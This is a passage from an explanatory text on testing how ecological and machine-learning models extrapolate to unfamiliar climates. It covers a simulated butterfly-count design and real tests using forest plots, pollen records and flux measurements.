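| Hump, peak at 14 °C: 26 exp(−(T − 14)²/50) | 24.0, 12.7 | 0, 11.3 | 7.7, 26.7 |
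| Threshold: 4 below 7 °C, otherwise 24 | 24.0, 24.0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Neither continuation is more accurate for every simulated true curve. When the true curve peaks at 14 °C, the constant continuation is exactly right at 16 °C only because the curve has risen and fallen back to 24, so a test at that temperature alone would be misleading.

The rainfall part is either 5R or R(T + 3)/2, where R is the yearly rainfall in metres and T is the temperature in °C. The two are equal at 7 °C, but in the second version, rain has a larger effect in warmer places. This gives ten truths in all. Actual numbers vary around the expected number according to a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

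Each training dataset has 200 places from a real climate map, with temperatures of 2 to 12 °C and 600 to 2,000 mm of rain. In one version, temperature and rainfall have a correlation of −0.8. In the other, the researchers select places so that the correlation is close to zero but the ranges stay the same. The models receive temperature and rainfall, either alone or with four irrelevant climate variables. The simulated observers either count every butterfly or miss each one with a probability of 40%.

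**Test regions.** There are five:

- The control consists of new places chosen in the same way as the training places.
- For collinearity shift, the places come from well-sampled parts of the correlated training data, but temperature and rainfall are almost uncorrelated among them.
- For novel combinations, the places are warm and wet or cold and dry, with both values inside their ranges. Models trained on uncorrelated data have seen such places, so their errors show how hard these places are to predict.
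- For novel ranges, the researchers copy the control places and change only the temperature, to −2, 14, 16 or 20 °C. With uncorrelated training data and no irrelevant inputs, this changes nothing but the range.
- The last region consists of real places at about 16 °C, where all the climate variables differ together.

The best-case reference is the generating formula with its coefficients estimated from the same counts, and the worst-case reference is the average training count. When the true relationship is linear, with a rainfall term of 5R, linear regression is itself the generating formula, so its success counts only as verification. The researchers score predictions by root mean square error and average signed error against the expected number of butterflies, and plot the fitted curves from −2 to 20 °C. When observers miss 40% of the butterflies, even a perfect model of the counts predicts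 40% too few, so the researchers also score predictions against the expected count to separate this error from extrapolation error.

The design has 10 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 80, settings. Suppose the researchers decide that a difference of 1 butterfly between models matters and want a standard error of at most 0.05. Running each setting 1,600 times is enough if the standard deviation between runs is at most 2, which they can check in a small pilot. That makes 128,000 datasets. Fitting five models and the generating formula to each dataset makes 768,000 fits. At one second per fit, this would take about nine days on one processor or 13 hours on 16.

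Siepe and colleagues advise researchers to state beforehand what would count as unacceptable performance or a relevant difference. The last table gives these criteria for each model under the simplest settings: uncorrelated training inputs, no irrelevant variables, complete counts and a rainfall part of 5R.

| Model | Claim under test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Its stability makes up for a slightly wrong shape | On the saturating truth, a larger error at 16 °C than the additive model |
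| Additive model | The slope at the edge is a useful guide just beyond it | On the saturating truth or the hump with its peak at 10 °C, a larger error at 14 °C than the random forest |
| Random forest | It is reliable once the response has levelled off | On the threshold truth, an error at 16 °C at least 1 above its control error |
| Gaussian process | Its uncertainty gives fair warning | On either hump, 95% intervals that contain the expected number less than 90% of the time at 16 °C |
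| ReLU network | It continues a straight trend correctly | On the linear truth, an error at 16 °C at least 1 above that of linear regression |

The researchers should report results for each true function separately instead of ranking the models by their average over all ten. The average depends on which functions the designers included, and adding two more straight lines would raise linear regression in the ranking.

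## Do results on simulated data hold for real systems?

Researchers invent all the true functions in a simulated test, however many they include, so a critic can object that the results describe their assumptions and not nature. Invented systems are also much simpler than real ones. Qiao and colleagues' virtual species live wherever three climate axes suit them, but where a real tree grows also depends on soil, fire, competitors and how far its seeds have spread since the last ice age.

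One reply is that a simulation's simplicity makes a model's failure harder to excuse. When a model fails on field data, the cause could be missed records, an unmeasured input or a change in the species itself. Researchers can rule these out in a simulation by giving the model every relevant input and recording every presence correctly. A model that still fails under these conditions cannot be reliable in general. Success shows only that the model can work when the simulation's assumptions hold. Zurell and co-authors and Rocchini and colleagues both hold this view.

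### Failures that may not matter

Every model extrapolates wrongly in some possible system. Suppose a model is fitted to counts of a simulated butterfly at temperatures up to 12 °C and then predicts the count at 16 °C. Whatever it predicts, some function matches all the counts up to 12 °C and gives a different count at 16 °C. A single failure therefore refutes only the claim that the model extrapolates reliably in every possible system, which no model could do. It counts against using the model in practice only if the real system could plausibly behave like the simulated one.

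For example, a random forest fails on the function f, which keeps rising by 2 butterflies per degree. But f gives 120 butterflies at 60 °C, a temperature that would kill every real butterfly. The simulated conditions can also be implausible. The highest novelty in Chen and colleagues' collinearity experiment is equivalent to 60 °C of warming for the butterfly, so a failure there would not matter to someone making a forecast for 2100.

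Knowing why a model failed on simulated data helps us judge whether it will also fail on real data. A random forest predicts constant values beyond the training range because of how decision trees work, so the same error will occur in any real system whose outcome keeps changing there. But a failure that depends on the exact shape of the simulated curve may never occur in a real system.

Researchers can also compare simulated results with tests on real data from unfamiliar conditions. However, Leroy and colleagues (2016) note in *virtualspecies, an R package to generate virtual species distributions* that real datasets each have many confounding factors, which makes it hard to generalise from a single one. The most useful real tests therefore cover many species, places or periods.

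### Trees in the opposite quarter of their range

Charney and colleagues (2021), in *A Test of Species Distribution Model Transferability Across Environmental and Geographic Space*, used records from 286,551 forest plots in the western United States to model 108 tree species with 19 climate variables and 11 algorithms, one of which combined the others. For each species, they divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of the plots where it grew. They trained each algorithm on one quarter and tested it on the diagonally opposite one.

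On held-out plots in the training quarter, every algorithm had an average AUC above 0.7. In the opposite quarter, the median AUC was still near 0.7 for most algorithms, but many common ones did worse than random (an AUC below 0.5) in about 30% of cases.

Most algorithms also predicted far too many presences, placing species with small ranges in most plots. A climate envelope similar to BIOCLIM was the exception, predicting presences more conservatively in the new quarter than in the training quarter. Qiao and colleagues found the same contrast between BIOCLIM and Maxent with virtual species.

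Charney and colleagues found that accuracy, measured by either AUC or the share of correct predictions, fell as the climate became less like that of the training plots. Greater geographic distance from those plots reduced only the AUC. Additive models were the most accurate in unfamiliar climates on average, but their accuracy also fell unusually steeply as the difference in climate grew.

A model can do worse than random if its training data cover only one side of a species' niche. Suppose a tree is most common at 10 °C and rarer in colder and warmer places. If the training quarter runs from 2 to 10 °C and the opposite quarter from 10 to 18 °C, the tree becomes more common with warmth in the first but rarer in the second. A model that continues the training trend then ranks the plots in the opposite quarter in exactly the wrong order. Dividing each species' range through its middle makes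 such cases more likely, although quarters of a mountainous region share many climates.

Charney and colleagues acknowledge that their test is stringent and probably truncates many niches. A forecast for 2100 would normally use the whole known range, so a 30% failure rate may be too pessimistic for such a forecast. They also used default settings and only climate inputs, because many ecologists do the same. Careful tuning, or data on soil and terrain, might have improved the predictions.

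Charney and colleagues' results do not support keeping only one variable from each strongly correlated pair, which worked well in Dormann and colleagues' simulation. When Charney and colleagues repeated their test with nine variables, no two of which had a correlation of 0.7 or more, ten algorithms performed about as well as before and the generalised linear model did worse. They had chosen the nine to discard as few variables as possible, not by how well each one predicted, so they may have dropped variables that the linear model needed.

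### Forests of the past 21,000 years

Pollen in old lake mud shows which plants grew nearby thousands of years ago, so researchers can test models on climates that no longer exist. In *Controlled comparison of species- and community-level models across novel climates and communities*, Maguire, Nieto-Lugilde and colleagues (2016) did this for 19 groups of plants, mostly genera, in eastern North America. They fitted models to one period and predicted others, using six climate variables from a simulation of the past 21,000 years.

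The AUC was above 0.7 when the two periods had similar climates and below 0.65 when both the climate and the mix of plants were most unfamiliar. Five types of model fitted each plant separately, and five matching types fitted all the plants together. Fitting them together generally helped in novel climates, but the average AUC of the two approaches differed by less than 0.1.

Fitzpatrick, Lorenz and colleagues (2018), in *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?*, used the relationship between model accuracy and climate novelty in the pollen record to project that accuracy will decline steadily over the coming decades. If emissions are high, they expect the climate of the late 21st century to be at least about as novel as the most novel climates of the past 21,000 years.

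An earlier conference abstract on this research was more pessimistic. In *How novel is too novel?* (2016), Fitzpatrick, Blois and colleagues reported that accuracy fell steeply as novelty increased to a certain level, and beyond that stayed only slightly better than random. They expected the climate to reach that level before 2060, depending on the emissions scenario.

Both forecasts assume that a given amount of novelty will reduce accuracy as much in the future as it did in the past. This may not hold, because the abstract also reports that different variables made past and future climates novel. Through much of the last ice age, the main variable was potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. For future climates, it is actual evapotranspiration, which also depends on how much water is available. If future novelty exceeds anything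 in the pollen record, the estimate of the models' accuracy is also an extrapolation.

A model can also have a good average score but fail in the most unusual places. Sang and Hamann (2019) found that species distribution models accurately reproduced species frequencies in most past plant communities, but failed to predict the unique features of three communities with no modern equivalent, including a widespread birch parkland.

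### Do explicit mechanisms help?

All the models in these tests are correlative, meaning they learn a statistical relationship between climate and where species live. *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections* (Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compared five such models with two process-based ones, PHENOFIT and CASTANEA. PHENOFIT calculates a tree's survival and reproduction from the timing of its leaves, flowers and fruit and from frost and drought damage. CASTANEA calculates a tree's carbon and water budgets.

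Process-based models might do better because of their equations or because researchers set their parameters from measurements of living trees. To separate these explanations, Van der Meersch and colleagues made two versions of each model. For the expert version, they took parameters from measurements, the literature and observations of the processes themselves. For the fitted version, they adjusted the parameters to reproduce the trees' current distribution, which is also how researchers fit correlative models.

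The researchers used all nine models to reconstruct the ranges of five European tree species over the past 12,000 years. Every reconstruction used the same simulation of seed dispersal to determine how quickly trees could reach newly suitable areas. The researchers compared the results with pollen records using the Sørensen index, 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of correctly predicted presences, b the number of false presences and c the number of missed presences. An index of 1 means the predicted presences match the records perfectly.

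They then estimated how quickly the index fell as the climate became less like that of the 20th century. Climatic dissimilarity ranges from 0, when the two climates overlap completely, to 1, when they do not overlap at all. The slopes below apply to the log-odds of the index, so the last column shows roughly what an index of 0.75 would become if dissimilarity rose by 0.1.

| Type of model | Slope | 95% interval | Example |
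|---|---|---|---|
| Correlative | −11.0 | −13.2 to −8.91 | 0.50 |
| Process-based, fitted | −6.07 | −8.62 to −3.55 | 0.62 |
| Process-based, expert | −4.44 | −7.07 to −1.77 | 0.66 |

The fitted versions of the process-based models lost accuracy much more slowly than the correlative models, although both were fitted to current distributions. This suggests that the equations matter more than the source of the parameters. But the process-based models also used daily weather, while the correlative models used only four climate summaries and two soil variables, so some of the advantage could come from more detailed inputs.

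The difference appeared only in very unfamiliar climates. In predictions for the past 8,200 years, the correlative models were not significantly better or worse than either kind of process-based model. When the researchers started the simulated migration 11,500 years ago or later, climate dissimilarity stayed below 0.3 and all the models performed similarly.

The process-based models' advantage therefore depends heavily on their maps for 12,000 to 11,750 years ago, which determined where the simulated trees began to spread. The climate of that period differed from the 20th century's about as much as the projected climate of the late 21st century does. The researchers could not check these starting maps against pollen. They infer that the process-based maps were better because simulations that started from them matched later pollen more closely.

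Overall, this agrees with the fertiliser example, in which a formula of the right shape helped most far from the data. But process-based models are not the best choice for every species. Van der Meersch and colleagues could build theirs only because scientists have studied the trees in great detail. They recommend correlative models where the climate changes moderately or data on a species' biology are scarce.

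### How much do the best methods gain on measured fluxes?

Fries and colleagues compared five machine-learning methods with linear regression and a constant prediction in FLUXtrapolation, the benchmark of carbon and water exchange. The three tests cover later years at known sites, 40 randomly chosen new sites, and the 40 warmest sites. The table gives the median error for water loss, in hundredths of a millimetre per hour. The yearly errors are errors in predicting how far each year departs from the site's average.

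| | Later years | New sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, best method | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Hourly, linear regression | 6.0 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Hourly, constant | 9.3 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Yearly, best method | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Yearly, linear regression | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Yearly, constant | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

At the warmest sites, the best method's hourly error was 25% lower than linear regression's and about half that of a constant prediction. Much of the gain over a constant probably comes from predicting that plants lose more water by day and in summer, a pattern common in the training data. For departures from a site's average year, the best method improved on a constant by only 4% to 15%. The figure for later years is especially uncertain because each site has at most four test years. Still, a model can predict hourly values well but be of little use for predicting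 how an unusually hot or dry year affects an ecosystem.

Fries and colleagues also averaged the improvement on linear regression across all three tests and six ways of summarising the data over time. At the median site, the best method reduced the error by 22% for water loss, 29% for photosynthesis and 33% for net carbon exchange. At sites with large errors (the 90th percentile), the reductions were 17%, 17% and 24%.

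Three of the five methods were designed to handle changes between training and test data, but none consistently beat ordinary boosted trees and neural networks. Group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst group in the training data, did especially badly at some of the warmest sites. At the 90th percentile, its error in average water loss was 5.7, compared with 5.4 for a constant prediction.

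Boosted trees beat linear regression even at the warmest sites, whereas in the simulations the trees' predictions levelled off at the edge of the training data and linear regression extrapolated correctly. Fries and colleagues chose these sites by average annual temperature, so the training data still contain hot summer hours from cooler sites. Much of the test is therefore probably interpolation, which trees do well. The true relationship is also unlikely to be linear.

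### Several explanations for the same error

In both real and simulated tests, accuracy usually falls as conditions become less familiar, and models with similar scores near the data can differ greatly further away. The results are less consistent about which correlative model is best. Using simulated data, Qiao and colleagues found large differences between algorithms in novel climates. Using real data, Charney and colleagues found no significant differences between algorithms when they analysed accuracy by geographic distance, and limited ones when they analysed it by climatic distance. One possible reason is that errors in real data, such as those from a missing soil variable, affect every algorithm and make their scores more alike.

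Missing inputs could also contribute to the failures on pollen data. Maguire and colleagues did not include carbon dioxide, which was scarcer during the ice age and affects how much water plants need. Biased sampling is another possible cause. Most of the flux sites are in North America and Europe, and the forest inventory recorded only trees with trunks wider than 12.7 cm, so a plot with only saplings counted as empty.

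The relationship between inputs and outcomes may also have changed. To estimate this change for the fluxes, Fries and colleagues gave more weight to test hours that resembled the training data, so that any remaining increase in error would not be due to different inputs. At the warmest sites, the error was still 21% larger than in training for water loss and 2% larger for photosynthesis. When they instead weighted both the training and test data towards conditions found in both, the increases were 17% and 8%. The size of the change is therefore uncertain, particularly for photosynthesis.

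Sometimes researchers can't tell why models fail on a real system. All nine of Van der Meersch and colleagues' models failed to place deciduous oaks in the British Isles before the sea cut the islands off from the continent. Jays or people may have carried acorns further than the dispersal simulation allowed, a single unlikely event may have brought the oaks there, or all the models may have started the oaks too far south.

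### Tuning a simulation to a real dataset

A simulation that closely imitates a real dataset can help separate these causes. Rocchini and colleagues list fitting a model to field data as one way to create a virtual species. Researchers can start with a plasmode simulation, which combines real inputs with simulated outcomes, and use the real survey locations. They can then adjust the noise and the number of presences until a model scores about as well on held-out simulated data as on held-out real data.

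Next, researchers apply the model to the new region. If the simulated error rises as much as the real one, extrapolation alone could explain the failure. If it rises less, they can test other causes one at a time by hiding an input, imitating a flaw in the survey or changing the true relationship. Bardon and colleagues isolated the effect of sampling this way by comparing the locations of real ocean measurements with random ones.

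The pattern of errors is more informative than their average. Suppose a straight line fitted to butterfly counts from 2 to 12 °C predicts 20 butterflies at 10 °C and 32 at 16 °C. The table shows how much the line would overpredict counts in a new region under each of four possible causes.

| Simulated cause | Excess at 10 °C | Excess at 16 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers fall above 12 °C, as in g | 0 | 16 |
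| A food plant missing from the inputs is scarcer, which reduces numbers by 40% | 8 | 12.8 |
| A new parasite kills 40% of the butterflies | 8 | 12.8 |
| Observers miss 40% of the butterflies | 8 | 12.8 |

If the counts match the predictions at 10 °C but not at 16 °C, the model has probably extended the curve wrongly. If the counts are 40% below the predictions at both temperatures, the other three causes explain the gap equally well, and no further analysis of the same counts can separate them. The simulation can still suggest what to measure next. Adding the food plant to the model would remove the error only if the plant's scarcity were the cause. Having two observers count independently at the same site could show how many butterflies each one misses.

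Researchers can also use a tuned simulation to check a diagnostic. They could apply the calculation of Fries and colleagues to simulated fluxes whose relationship with all the inputs never changes. Any increase in error that remained after the weighting would then be an artefact. For example, if the held-out training hours came from sites that the model had been trained on, the training error would be too low and the relationship would seem to have changed.

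Researchers could fit a hump-shaped climate response to each western US tree species' records from all four quarters, use it to simulate new records at the same plots, and repeat the test. If about 30% of the predictions again did worse than random, truncated niches would be enough to explain the real failures. If only 5% did, something missing from the simulation, such as soil or competition, would probably be involved. This works because the real records also cover the test quarter, so they help determine the simulated response there. No such records exist for the climate of 2100, so researchers must again choose how the response continues.
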